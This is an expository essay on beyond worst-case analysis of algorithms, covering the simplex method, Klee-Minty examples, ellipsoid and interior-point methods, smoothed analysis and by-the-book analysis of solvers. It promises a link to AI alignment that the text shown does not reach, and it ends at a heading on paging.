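# Beyond Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms, and What It Implies for AI Alignment

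## Worst-case analysis and the puzzle of the simplex method

Computer scientists usually judge algorithms by worst-case analysis, which scores an algorithm by its performance on the input of a given size that it handles worst. This score is a good guide for many problems but badly misleading for some. Since the 1970s, theorists have developed other ways to judge algorithms, a field now called beyond worst-case analysis. The field bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because some alignment researchers want guarantees that hold on every input a system could encounter, however unlikely.

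### Scoring an algorithm by its worst input

Analysts need some such convention because, for nearly any two algorithms, each is faster than the other on some inputs. Tim Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of two methods for sorting a list of n items. InsertionSort goes through the list and moves each item back past any larger items in front of it. If the list is already in order, nothing moves and the running time is proportional to n. If the list is in reverse order, every item has to pass all the items before it, which takes n(n-1)/2 moves, so the running time grows like n^2. MergeSort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves. Its running time is proportional to n log n whatever the initial order.

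InsertionSort is better on sorted lists and MergeSort on badly scrambled ones. Worst-case analysis compares only the maximum running time of each algorithm over all inputs of size n. By that measure MergeSort is better, since its running time grows as n log n while InsertionSort's grows as n^2. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, the worst case is about 20 million steps for MergeSort and a trillion for InsertionSort.

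The most important distinction in this kind of analysis is between polynomial and exponential growth. A running time is polynomial if it never exceeds a constant times a fixed power of the input size, such as n^2 or n^3. It is exponential if it grows by a constant factor each time the input grows by one, as 2^n does. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps handles an input of size 50 in about a tenth of a millisecond, while one that takes 2^n steps runs for 13 days. At size 100, the polynomial algorithm takes a millisecond and the exponential one takes nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Theorists therefore call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time.

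Roughgarden gives several reasons why worst-case analysis became the dominant approach. A good worst-case bound holds for every application, so users do not need to know which inputs will turn up. In *CS264*, a Stanford lecture course, Roughgarden (2017) gives the example of a programmer writing the default sorting routine for a new programming language, who can assume almost nothing about the lists people will sort with it. Worst-case bounds are also usually easier to prove than the alternatives. Average-case analysis, for example, requires a probability distribution over inputs, and the calculations tend to be harder.

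A surprising number of basic problems have algorithms with good worst-case guarantees. Most algorithms in an undergraduate course run in linear or near-linear time on every input. Their worst case is a fair summary of their general performance because any correct algorithm for such a problem has to read its whole input, which already takes linear time. A near-linear algorithm therefore has little room to be much faster on one input than on another.

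### Linear programs and the simplex method

Linear programming is the best-known case in which worst-case analysis goes wrong. A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear function of d variables subject to n linear inequalities (from here on, n is the number of inequalities). Suppose a workshop makes x1 tables and x2 chairs a day, with a profit of 3 on each table and 2 on each chair. It can make at most four pieces a day in total, and at most three tables. The owner wants to maximize 3x1 + 2x2 subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 4, x1 ≤ 3, x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0.

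On graph paper, each inequality rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The remaining points form the feasible region, here a four-sided figure with corners (0,0), (3,0), (3,1) and (0,4). Points of equal profit lie on parallel lines. As such a line slides across the region in the direction of rising profit, the last points it touches include a corner. In the workshop that corner is (3,1), with a profit of 11.

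With more variables the region becomes a many-sided solid, called a polytope, but if a best point exists, some corner is still a best point. Checking every corner is impractical for large programs because the number of corners can be exponential in d. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher value, repeating this until no neighbour is better. The region has no dents, so a corner that no neighbour improves on is the best overall. In the workshop example, the method might go from (0,0) to (3,0), for a profit of 9, then to (3,1), and stop. Each move is called a pivot step, and researchers use the number of pivot steps as a stand-in for running time.

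Often several neighbours are better than the current corner, and a pivot rule determines which of them comes next. Dantzig's original rule, also called the largest-coefficient rule, changes the variable that brings the most gain per unit of change. The greatest-improvement rule picks the neighbour with the largest total gain. The steepest-edge rule picks the one with the most gain per unit of distance along the edge, and Black (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Many Pivot Rules for the Simplex Method*, describes it as the rule of choice in practice. Bland's rule is cruder. It numbers the possible moves in advance and takes the lowest-numbered one that brings any gain.

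### The Klee-Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty contrived a family of linear programs that the simplex method does not solve in polynomial time, although its speed in practice had suggested it might solve every linear program that quickly. A small member of the family has two variables and a parameter, epsilon, between 0 and 1/2. With epsilon = 1/4, the problem is to maximize x2 subject to 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and x1/4 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 - x1/4. The feasible region is a square with its right side shortened. Its corners are (0,0), (1,1/4), (1,3/4) and (0,1), and the optimum is (0,1).

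Suppose the simplex method starts at (0,0) and follows Bland's rule, with moves in x1 numbered before moves in x2. Moving x1 from 0 to 1 along the sloping lower edge raises x2 from 0 to 1/4, so the method goes to (1,1/4). Moving x1 back would lower x2, so the method next goes straight up to (1,3/4). The upper edge slopes the other way, so moving x1 back to 0 raises x2 and brings the method to (0,1). The method has taken three steps and visited all four corners, although the left-hand edge runs directly from (0,0) to (0,1).

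Adding a third variable, with x2/4 ≤ x3 ≤ 1 - x2/4, and maximizing x3 increases the number of steps from three to seven. On the floor of the new region, x3 rises whenever x2 does, so the method first follows the whole two-variable path, which takes three steps. It then has to move up to the ceiling, where x3 rises whenever x2 falls, and it follows the two-variable path in reverse for three more steps. It visits all eight corners, with x3 taking the values 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. The general constraint is epsilon · x_(j-1) ≤ x_j ≤ 1 - epsilon · x_(j-1), and each new variable doubles the number of steps and adds one. With d variables the method takes 2^d - 1 steps, even though a single edge connects the start to the optimum in every dimension.

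For d = 50 this comes to about 10^15 steps, or some 36 years at a million steps per second. In ordinary use, the simplex method takes far fewer steps. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, cite observations from the 1950s to the 2020s that the number of pivot steps grows linearly with the size of the program. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, puts the number of steps at no more than a modest multiple of the number of variables. The University of Victoria's *CSC 445/545 Notes 1.6* quote Dantzig's early figures for programs with m constraints, where m was less than 50. These programs usually took fewer than 3m/2 steps and only rarely took 3m. For m near 50, that is usually fewer than about 75 steps and rarely about 150.

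The effect of the example depends on the pivot rule. In the form above, it sends Bland's rule along the long path, but the other three rules go straight up the left-hand edge, where the gain is 1 instead of 1/4. Dantzig's rule is sensitive to units of measurement, though. If x1 is counted in tens, one unit of it brings a gain of 2.5, and Dantzig's rule takes the long path too. Klee and Minty's own program was built to defeat Dantzig's rule. *Klee-Minty Example*, an interactive page at Princeton, has a version on which the largest-coefficient rule takes 2^d - 1 steps and the smallest-coefficient rule, the opposite choice, takes one. Robert Jeroslow found a similar example for the greatest-improvement rule in 1973, and Donald Goldfarb and William Sit adapted the construction to the steepest-edge rule in 1979. All the standard rules now have exponential examples, but these are different linear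 programs, each built for a particular rule. Black has since shown that the steepest-edge rule has an exponential example for every way of measuring distance.

For decades this left open whether a cleverer rule might be polynomial on every input. No rule can be if the method moves only from corner to corner along edges, because the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The conjecture held that any corner of a polytope can be reached from any other in a number of edges that is polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof on November 24, 2026. Some pairs of corners in the new polytopes have no short route between them, unlike in the Klee-Minty cube, where a short route exists but a bad rule misses it.

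This matters little in practice. Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* an AI model's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts also makes the more important point that real implementations do not keep to exact corners.

### The ellipsoid and interior-point methods

The simplex method's exponential worst case matters more because another algorithm for linear programming avoids it. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, large enough to contain all the solutions, and tests whether the centre is a solution. If it is not, the method uses a violated inequality to discard half of the ellipsoid, draws a slightly smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half, and tests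 its centre.

The ellipsoid method has a far better worst-case running time than simplex, but it is far slower in practice because, as Wright explains, its worst-case running time is also its typical one. With d variables, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by roughly e^(-1/(2d)), which is a reduction of about one percent for d = 50. Shrinking the ellipsoid tenfold in every direction then means reducing its volume by a factor of 10^50, which takes about 11,500 steps. No inputs are easy for the ellipsoid method, whereas simplex is fast on almost everything people give it. The ellipsoid method is also numerically unstable, so it needs more precise arithmetic as the steps go on.

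Interior-point methods make the contrast less stark. These methods, the first prominent one of which Narendra Karmarkar announced in 1984, approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible region rather than along its edges. They have polynomial worst-case bounds, and in practice the number of steps grows only very slowly with the size of the program. Karmarkar's own version did not live up to early claims that it could compete with simplex, but good interior-point software was appearing by the end of the 1980s, and the competition led the makers of simplex software to improve their products greatly. Choosing a polynomial algorithm for linear programming would therefore not be a mistake today, provided it was an interior-point method.

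Simplex is still in use. The software company MOSEK spent years rewriting its simplex code from scratch. *On reimplementing the simplex optimizers in MOSEK* (Friberg, 2026) presents simplex as an essential part of the company's solver, but notes that it quickly falls behind interior-point methods if it enters dense or numerically unstable regions. One large use is in problems whose variables must be whole numbers, which require a solver to solve many closely related linear programs.

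### Roughgarden's assessment

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the analysis. Roughgarden distinguishes three goals: to predict or explain how an algorithm will perform, to rank algorithms against each other, and to inspire new ones. Worst-case analysis predicts performance poorly, except for algorithms whose performance hardly varies between inputs of the same size, and even there Roughgarden's lecture calls its accuracy "more by accident than by design". It ranks algorithms well for some problems, such as finding shortest paths, but badly for linear programming. It has been very successful at inspiring new algorithms, such as interior-point methods, which came out of a search for polynomial bounds that the simplex method could not provide.

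Roughgarden also makes three complaints about worst-case analysis. The first is that it is too pessimistic. The standard example is the simplex method, which takes 2^d - 1 steps in the worst case but usually only a small multiple of d in practice. Smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to the input, is one attempt to close this gap. The second complaint is that worst-case analysis can rank algorithms wrongly, as when it puts the ellipsoid method ahead of simplex. The third is that it can fail to tell good algorithms from bad ones, as with rules for managing a computer's fast memory.

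The third complaint, that worst-case analysis has no model of data, is the most fundamental. Roughgarden writes that its model, if it has one, is Murphy's Law: whatever algorithm one picks, the input will be the one that suits it least. The bad input for Bland's rule is easy for the smallest distance-based rule change, so the analyst tests each pivot rule on a different linear program, and no real collection of linear programs behaves like that. Worst-case analysis also has no way to describe what real inputs have in common, which is often the reason an algorithm works well. Its main attraction is that it assumes nothing about the data. That suits someone writing a default sorting routine, but someone who schedules the same airline every week knows a good deal about next week's linear program and cannot use that knowledge in the analysis.

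Roughgarden allows one exception, for security. An attacker who knows which algorithm a server runs can work out the algorithm's worst-case input and send it repeatedly. In that setting, it is realistic to assume that the input depends on the choice of algorithm.

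## Average-case and smoothed analysis

Average-case analysis assumes a random input rather than the worst one. It fixes a probability distribution over the inputs of each size and judges an algorithm by its expected running time under that distribution. If C(x) is the running time on input x, measured for example in pivot steps, the average-case running time is the expectation E[C(x)] instead of the maximum. A few very slow inputs have little effect on this average if they are improbable enough. But the result depends on the distribution, which the analyst has to choose.

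### Random linear programs

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several mathematicians proved that the simplex method is fast on average, each using a different definition of a random linear program. Karl Heinz Borgwardt studied programs that maximize c·x subject to a_i·x ≤ 1 for i = 1, ..., n. The objective c is fixed, and each vector a_i is drawn independently from a distribution that favours no direction. Geometrically, the constraints are n flat walls facing random directions, and the feasible region is everything on the origin's side of all of them. The origin satisfies every inequality, so a feasible point always exists.

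Borgwardt analysed the shadow vertex rule, a pivot rule that later also became the main tool of smoothed analysis. *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Dadush and Huiberts, 2020) summarizes the results. If the entries of the a_i follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected length of the rule's path grows like d^(3/2) · √(log n) once n is very large compared with d. Squaring the number of inequalities therefore lengthens the path by only about 40 percent. To find a starting corner, Borgwardt first solved the program with all but two variables set to zero, then freed the others one at a time. This takes one path for each added variable, so the total length stays polynomial.

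Steve Smale also drew the right-hand sides and the objective at random, and analysed a variant of the simplex method that changes both gradually. Nimrod Megiddo later gave the best bound on the expected number of steps in this model. The bound depends only on the smaller of n and d, and grows exponentially with it. If the number of variables is fixed, the expected number of steps therefore stays below a constant however many inequalities there are.

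Ilan Adler and Mordecai Haimovich independently tried a weaker assumption. They let the numbers in the program be arbitrary and randomized only the direction of each inequality, choosing ≤ or ≥ by coin flip. The expected path length is then at most proportional to the smaller of n and d, and follow-up work produced complete algorithms whose expected number of steps grows as the square of that number. Dadush and Huiberts call the path bound remarkable but report a common criticism that almost all of these programs have no solution once n is somewhat larger than d. With two variables, for example, ten lines in general position cut the plane into 56 pieces, but there are 1,024 ways to choose a side of each line, so about 95 percent of the choices leave no feasible point.

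### What is wrong with random inputs

Real linear programs do not look like any of these. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) call this a major weakness of average-case analysis, because random programs lack the recognizable structure of real ones. An airline's scheduling program, for instance, repeats a few kinds of inequality, once for each flight or crew, and most of them involve only a handful of variables. Independent random draws would essentially never produce such a pattern.

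An average over all random programs also gives very little information about the programs near any particular one, as Spielman and Teng (2004) point out in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. Suppose a program contains 1,000 numbers, and the random model draws each number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. By a rough calculation, the neighbourhood of programs that differ from this one by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each number has a probability below 10^-1700. The simplex method could take exponential time throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably changing the average, so Borgwardt's theorem would give no reassurance to a company whose programs all lie there.

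Using average-case analysis to design algorithms creates a different problem. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that it can encourage "overfitting" an algorithm to one assumption about its inputs. BucketSort, for example, can sort a million numbers between 0 and 1 by dividing the range into a million equal buckets, putting each number in its bucket, and running InsertionSort inside each one. If the numbers are uniformly random, only about half a million pairs share a bucket, and the running time is linear. If the numbers all fall within a millionth of each other, they may share a single bucket, and InsertionSort has up to 500 billion pairs to put in order. MergeSort doesn't rely on any such assumption, so its running time hardly changes.

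Average-case analysis is still useful where people know the input distribution well. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) calls it far too specific except in applications with a stable and well-understood input distribution. No single distribution plausibly models the inputs to a general-purpose method like simplex, whose users range from airlines to oil refineries.

### The definition of smoothed analysis

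Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 as a compromise. An adversary picks any input at all, chance adds a little noise to it, and the algorithm's score is its expected cost on the noisy input. As a formula, the smoothed cost is

max over x of E[C(x + sigma · g)],

where g is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x ranges over inputs of a given size on a fixed scale. The maximum comes from worst-case analysis and the expectation from average-case analysis. The adversary knows the algorithm and the value of sigma but has to choose x before the noise arrives.

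For linear programs, the adversary chooses the objective and all n inequalities. Each inequality is scaled so that its numbers form a vector of length at most 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma is then added to every number in the inequalities, but not to the objective. At sigma = 0, the smoothed complexity equals the worst-case complexity. As sigma grows, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice and the result approaches Borgwardt's average case. With 100 variables and sigma = 0.01, the noise in an inequality has a length of about 0.1, so most of the adversary's structure remains. At sigma = 0.1, the noise is as large as the inequality itself. Most research therefore concerns small sigma.

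Spielman and Teng say that an algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its smoothed running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/sigma, so the bound may grow as the noise shrinks. They considered requiring a polynomial in log(1/sigma) instead, but this would demand almost as much as worst-case analysis. An algorithm that met this requirement would solve every linear program in polynomial time, because one could add exponentially small noise, too small to affect the answer. The standard bad examples for the simplex method remain bad under exponentially small noise, so the pivot rules that are slow on them cannot meet the stricter requirement.

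Later work often uses a more general definition, described in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution directly. The adversary can choose any distribution that does not concentrate too much probability in a small region, such as Gaussian noise around a chosen point.

### A toy example

A one-dimensional example shows why a little noise can make a large difference. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and n is the size of the problem. The algorithm takes n steps everywhere except in one interval of width 2^-n, where it takes 2^n. For n = 50, the worst case takes about 10^15 steps.

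Now suppose the adversary chooses a point and we add uniform noise of width s, so the actual input is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of length s around that point. The adversary does best by choosing the middle of the bad interval, but even then the input lands in it with probability at most 2^-n / s. The bad interval therefore adds at most 2^n · 2^-n / s = 1/s to the expected running time, for a total of at most n + 1/s. With n = 50 and s = 0.01, this bound is 150. The average-case running time, for an input drawn uniformly from the whole range, is about 51.

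The bound holds because the bad interval is narrow in proportion to how slow the algorithm is on it. If the interval were wider than the noise, the adversary could choose its centre, the noisy input would always stay inside, and the expected running time would remain 10^15. An interval somewhat narrower than the noise would hardly be better. At a width of 0.001, one noisy input in ten would land in it, and the expected running time would be about 10^14. The running time on the interval must also be finite, because if the algorithm ran forever there, the expected running time would be infinite for every s, however small the chance of landing in the interval.

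In one dimension, smoothed running time exceeds average running time by at most a factor of about 1/s, which is 100 here. With 1,000 numbers in the input, the noise covers a fraction of the space closer to s^1000, and the gap can be vastly larger. Average-case results for the simplex method therefore did not imply smoothed ones. Proving a smoothed bound means showing that bad inputs are rare in every neighborhood, including those an adversary would choose. In the SciLogs interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeats Teng's image of someone wearing boxing gloves, who could not build a linear program that takes a long time to solve.

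### Spielman and Teng's theorem

Spielman and Teng announced their main theorem in 2001 and published the full proof in 2004. It states that a version of the simplex method that uses the shadow vertex rule has polynomial smoothed complexity. This means that for every linear program an adversary can choose, the expected number of pivot steps after noise is added is at most polynomial in n, d and 1/sigma. For small sigma, the bound grows as d^55 · n^86 · sigma^-30, ignoring logarithmic factors.

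These exponents are far too large to predict actual running times. For 50 variables and 100 inequalities, d^55 · n^86 is about 10^265, while the feasible region has at most about 10^29 corners, the number of ways to choose 50 inequalities out of 100. Assuming that the method visits every corner would therefore give a better estimate at this size. The theorem did establish that the smoothed running time grows polynomially. The shadow vertex rule also takes exponentially many steps on some inputs, but the theorem shows that such inputs cannot fill any neighbourhood the size of the noise. Spielman concedes in the SciLogs interview that the variant they analysed is not the most used one.

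### The shadow of a polytope

They chose this rule because its whole path has a simple geometric description. The method starts at a corner that is optimal for some other objective c' and gradually changes the objective to the real one, c, by raising t from 0 to 1 in (1 - t)c' + tc. Whenever a neighbouring corner becomes better than the current one, the method moves to it, so at t = 1 it has reached the optimum for c.

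Next, we project the feasible region onto the plane that contains c and c'. The projection, called the shadow, is a polygon. Every corner the method visits projects to a corner of this polygon, so the number of pivot steps is at most the number of the polygon's corners. An ordinary cube in 50 dimensions has about 10^15 corners, but its shadow has at most 100. The rule still takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, because deformed cubes related to Klee and Minty's can have shadows with all 2^d corners. Hosseini (2026), in *U-Examples*, cites a construction by Black on which the rule takes exponentially many steps for every choice of plane.

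A polygon of limited size can have that many corners only if its edges are extremely short or its corners extremely blunt, and noise makes both unlikely. A corner of the feasible region is a point where d inequalities hold exactly. It can be nearly flat only if those inequalities are close to redundant, and random changes to the numbers tend to remove that near-redundancy.

Turning this into a proof is harder, because the noise also determines which sets of inequalities form corners and which of those corners the method visits. Under the shadow vertex rule, a corner is on the path exactly when it is optimal for one of the mixtures of c' and c, so the proof can test each corner without following the method step by step. Spielman and Teng worked with a dual polygon that has at least as many edges as the shadow has corners. They drew two rays at a small angle to each other and showed that the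 probability of the rays crossing different edges is at most proportional to the angle. Adding up these probabilities around the full circle bounds the expected number of edges.

For a plane chosen in advance, this gives a bound that grows only as sigma^-6. The exponent of 30 comes from the search for a starting corner. The algorithm searches in the noisy program, so the plane it uses depends on the noise. Spielman and Teng handled this dependence by treating the noise as two successive rounds, a larger one that nearly determines the plane and a much smaller one that keeps the shadow simple. The smaller round has a size proportional to sigma^5, and substituting that into the sigma^-6 bound gives sigma^-30.

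### From sigma^-30 to sigma^-1/2

Later researchers simplified the proof and reduced the exponents. In 2009 Roman Vershynin showed how to find a starting corner by adding random inequalities to the program, which makes the plane nearly independent of the noise. This lowered the noise term to sigma^-4 and replaced the factor of n^86 with powers of log n. Dadush and Huiberts then found a much shorter argument. The dual polygon fits into a circle of radius not much more than 1, so its perimeter is at most a little over 2π. With noise, the edges that matter have expected length at least about sigma^2 / (d^2 · √(log n)). Dividing the perimeter by this length gives a bound of about sigma^-2 · d^2 · √(log n).

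This count is loose when some edges are long and others short. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, improved it to sigma^-3/2 by using angles as well as lengths. Bach and Huiberts took the same approach further. A simplified version of their argument, without the factors of d and log n, goes as follows. Call an edge of the shadow long if it is longer than r. The perimeter can contain at most about 1/r long edges. At a corner where both edges are short, the noise typically forces the polygon to turn by at least about sigma/r. A convex polygon turns through 360 degrees in total, so it can have at most about r/sigma such corners. If r is the square root of sigma, both counts are about sigma^-1/2.

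The remaining obstacle was that an adversary who knows the plane can choose a feasible region whose shadow on it has many corners. Earlier proofs used the noise in the data to rule this out, which made their bounds worse. Bach and Huiberts instead put randomness into the algorithm by choosing one of the two objectives that define the plane at random. The adversary then cannot know the plane in advance, and the noise term falls from sigma^-3/2 to sigma^-1/2. Numerical experiments by Huiberts and colleagues suggest that the shadow on a fixed plane can have as many as about sigma^-3/4 corners, so the change may well have been necessary.

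| Result | Noise term | Value at sigma = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | sigma^-30 | 10^60 |
| Vershynin | sigma^-4 | 100,000,000 |
| Dadush and Huiberts | sigma^-2 | 10,000 |
| Huiberts and colleagues | sigma^-3/2 | 1,000 |
| Bach and Huiberts | sigma^-1/2 | 10 |

The improvement matters most when the noise is small. Reducing sigma tenfold multiplies Spielman and Teng's noise term by 10^30, but multiplies Bach and Huiberts's term by only about three. A guarantee that worsens slowly as the noise shrinks is more convincing, because it covers inputs much closer to the ones the adversary chose.

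### How close the bounds are to the truth

The full upper bound of Bach and Huiberts is a constant times sigma^(-1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) pivot steps for small sigma. They also proved a lower bound of a constant times sigma^(-1/2) · d^(1/2) · (log(4/sigma))^(-1/4). Both bounds have the same power of sigma, apart from the log(4/sigma) factor in the lower bound. The lower bound holds for every pivot rule because it bounds the length of the shortest route between two corners of the noisy region.

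In the construction behind it, the adversary places so many walls around the origin, facing so many directions, that the region they enclose is still nearly a ball after the noise. Each step can advance only about the square root of sigma, so crossing the region takes about sigma^-1/2 steps.

This lower bound needs (4/sigma)^d inequalities. At sigma = 0.01, that is 64 million for three variables and about 10^26 for ten. Bach and Huiberts say that it is no guide to real-world performance. The result shows that nobody can improve the power of sigma in the upper bound while keeping the dependence on n down to powers of log n. Some other pivot rule could still have a better bound for programs with a realistic number of inequalities. Huiberts and colleagues have a lower bound with the same power of sigma that needs only 4d - 13 inequalities, but it applies to the shadow vertex rule with a fixed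 plane, not to simplex methods in general.

The dependence on the number of variables, d, is also unsettled. The upper bound grows as d^(11/4) and the lower bound as d^(1/2). For 50 variables and 100 inequalities, d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) is about 700,000, before including the noise term and the unknown constant. In practice, programs of about this size usually take around a hundred steps. Smoothed analysis therefore explains why running times are not exponential in practice, but it does not yet explain the roughly linear growth that users see. Bach and colleagues also object that programs with Gaussian noise differ from real ones.

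## Where smoothed analysis falls short, and models based on real inputs

Researchers justify the noise in smoothed analysis in several ways. Some take the theorem to mean that slow inputs are isolated, so almost any small change to one makes it fast. Others say the noise models rounding errors in computer arithmetic or errors in the data. Roughgarden, for example, points to the measurement errors and uncertainty in any real problem. Bach and colleagues argue that real linear programs fit none of these interpretations.

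### Objections to the noise

Real linear programs are sparse. Typically, fewer than 0.1% of their coefficients are non-zero. A program with 10,000 variables and 10,000 inequalities has 100 million coefficients, so at that density an average inequality involves fewer than ten variables. With probability 1, Gaussian noise makes all 100 million non-zero. The known slow examples are sparse too. For example, each inequality of the Klee-Minty cube involves at most two variables. A theorem about the dense programs that noise produces therefore doesn't show that slow programs are isolated among sparse ones.

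Spielman and Teng recognized this weakness and suggested noise that changes only the non-zero entries. Bach and colleagues show that Bland's rule can still be slow under such noise. In the two-variable Klee-Minty example, suppose noise changes the coefficient 1/4 to 0.23 in the lower inequality and to 0.27 in the upper one. The corners are now (0,0), (1,0.23), (1,0.73) and (0,1), and Bland's rule still visits all four. The same holds in every dimension, so the number of steps remains exponential even if the noise has a fixed size. This counterexample applies only to Bland's rule, so a better pivot rule might still be fast under sparse noise. Nobody has proposed another sparse version of smoothed analysis.

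The second objection is that the smoothed bounds do not reflect the harm that rounding can do. Solver manuals advise against coarse rounding because it can create corners that should not exist. For example, the lines x + 3y = 3 and x/3 + y = 1.1 are parallel, but if a user enters 1/3 as 0.333, they cross at (-300, 101), and the solver may have to deal with a meaningless corner far from the real problem. The smoothed bounds, however, improve as the noise grows. A hundredfold increase in sigma reduces Bach and Huiberts's bound on the number of steps tenfold. This seems to favor coarse rounding, although an upper bound that falls with more noise does not strictly imply that running times fall too.

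The third objection is that noise changes each coefficient independently, while the coefficients of a real program may depend on each other. PILOT4, a standard benchmark program, has an inequality with coefficients such as -15.79081 and 717.562256, whose left-hand side must be at least 23.387405. In one experiment, researchers computed the optimal solution and then changed the inequality's coefficients at random by up to 0.1% each. The old solution violated the new inequality half the time. The average violation was 125% of the required value, where 100% would mean that the left-hand side had dropped to zero. (Bach and colleagues give the average as 150%, but that is the level that 18% of the samples exceeded.)

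Changes of 0.1% can have such an effect only if the terms on the left-hand side are very large and nearly cancel. A violation of 150% requires terms whose absolute values add up to at least 35,000. Bach and colleagues assume that the program was written competently, and infer that its coefficients are accurate and related in ways that independent noise destroys. The experiment comes from robust optimization, where a common reading is instead that the coefficients are uncertain and the optimal solution is unreliable. Because both readings are possible, the experiment is weaker evidence than the sparsity of real programs, which anyone can check by counting zeros.

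### By-the-book analysis

As an alternative, Bach and colleagues propose by-the-book analysis, which has three phases. Researchers first study how software implements an algorithm and what its real inputs look like, using source code, manuals, interviews and measurements. They then turn some of these observations into a mathematical model, which can describe the software as well as the input. Finally, they prove a bound for the model with whatever mathematical tools work. It would be against the method to prove a bound in terms of a convenient parameter first and then look for reasons why that parameter should be small in practice.

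For the simplex method, they read the source code of two open-source solvers, Glop and HiGHS. For two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, they read the manuals and interviewed the developers. All four accept solutions that violate an inequality by a tiny amount. The default tolerance is 10^-6 in Glop, Gurobi and MOSEK, and 10^-7 in HiGHS. Some tolerance is unavoidable because computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, and solving the equations that define a corner can easily lose ten digits of accuracy.

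Solvers also change the problem on purpose. Gurobi's and MOSEK's developers confirmed that all their simplex codes use perturbations, initially proportional in size to the tolerance. If the method stalls, the software can add larger ones. HiGHS randomly perturbs the objective at the start of the dual simplex method, a variant that works on an equivalent form of the problem. Glop can do the same, but doesn't by default. One purpose of perturbation is to separate walls of the feasible region that meet at a single corner, where the simplex method can otherwise take many steps without moving. Users had noticed that larger perturbations often work better, but no theory explained why.

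In the model, the algorithm randomly loosens the bound on the right-hand side of each inequality by at most the tolerance. In the workshop example, x1 + x2 ≤ 4 might become x1 + x2 ≤ 4.0000006, which moves a wall slightly outwards without tilting it. The coefficients on the left-hand side, called the constraint matrix, stay as the user entered them, so zeros remain zeros and any relations between coefficients still hold. Smoothed analysis assumes that the input is noisy, but this model allows any input because the algorithm adds the noise itself.

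The expected number of pivot steps is then at most a constant times

d^1.5 · ln n · √( (M / feasTol) · ln( d · kappa · N · ln n / (feasTol · optTol) ) ).

As before, d is the number of variables and n the number of inequalities. FeasTol is the amount by which a solution may violate an inequality, and optTol is a similar tolerance for optimality. M is the mean width of the feasible region, the distance across it averaged over all directions. Kappa measures how much precision can be lost, in the worst case, when solving the equations for a corner, and N is a bound on the size of the objective. Kappa and N appear only inside a logarithm, so even very large values have little effect.

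The proof resembles those in smoothed analysis. At each corner, d inequalities hold exactly and the others have some slack. Random loosening makes it unlikely that another wall passes very close to a corner. The algorithm uses the shadow vertex rule and starts from a random objective, so most corners on its path are clearly optimal for some mixture of the random objective and the real one. A step between two such corners makes substantial progress, either in the value of one objective or in the shift from one objective to the other. Because the total progress available is limited, so is the number of steps.

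The proof predicts that the shadow curves most where its edges are shortest, provided the plane is partly random. Stefan Fischer had drawn shadows of benchmark programs in 1998, including two of a program called scagr25. The predicted pattern appears in the one with a random objective but not in the one with a fixed objective, although this is a comparison by eye on a single program.

### How well the theorem fits practice

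The bound holds for every linear program, but it is useful only if M is not too large. Bach and colleagues estimated M for programs from two benchmark libraries by measuring the feasible region in 100 random directions. In MIPLIB 2017, where they could measure 186 of 240 programs, most had a smaller mean width than a cube with sides of length 1, which has a mean width of about 25 in 1,000 dimensions. The results were less favourable in the older NETLIB library, where 18 of the 58 programs they could measure had a mean width above 10,000. Bach and colleagues suspect that these programs use badly chosen units, which solvers usually correct before they start. They have not yet tested this, or whether programs with a large mean width take longer to solve.

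The bound is still far above the number of steps that users see. Bach and colleagues suggest a mean width of at most 1,000, tolerances of 10^-6 and an N below 10^9 as reasonable values. With these values, their explicit formula for the main phase of the algorithm gives about 150 billion steps for 50 variables and 100 inequalities, compared with around a hundred in practice. The bound's growth rate is more realistic. Doubling both the variables and the inequalities multiplies the bound by a little over three, whereas doubling the dimension of the Klee-Minty cube roughly squares the number of steps. But the bound's d^1.5 growth is still faster than the nearly linear growth seen in practice.

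The formula also implies that a tolerance 100 times larger should reduce the number of steps by up to a factor of ten. Bach and colleagues know of no reports of such a large effect. This resembles their own complaint about smoothed analysis and precision. They attribute the problem to a proof that relies only on the perturbations to guarantee progress, and expect that a better bound would also have to use the shape of the feasible region.

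The model of the software is also incomplete. It assumes exact arithmetic, but real solvers' arithmetic is inexact, which is why they have tolerances. It perturbs the bounds once, at the start, while real solvers add and remove perturbations as they go. It relies on the shadow vertex rule, which solvers rarely use because it is hard to follow reliably with rounded numbers. The steepest-edge rule is the most common choice, but theorists lack suitable tools for analyzing it.

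Bach and colleagues also admit that they did not strictly follow their own method. They had planned to use the diameter of the feasible region but switched to mean width during the proof because it gave a better bound and was easier to measure.

### A parameterized guarantee for paging

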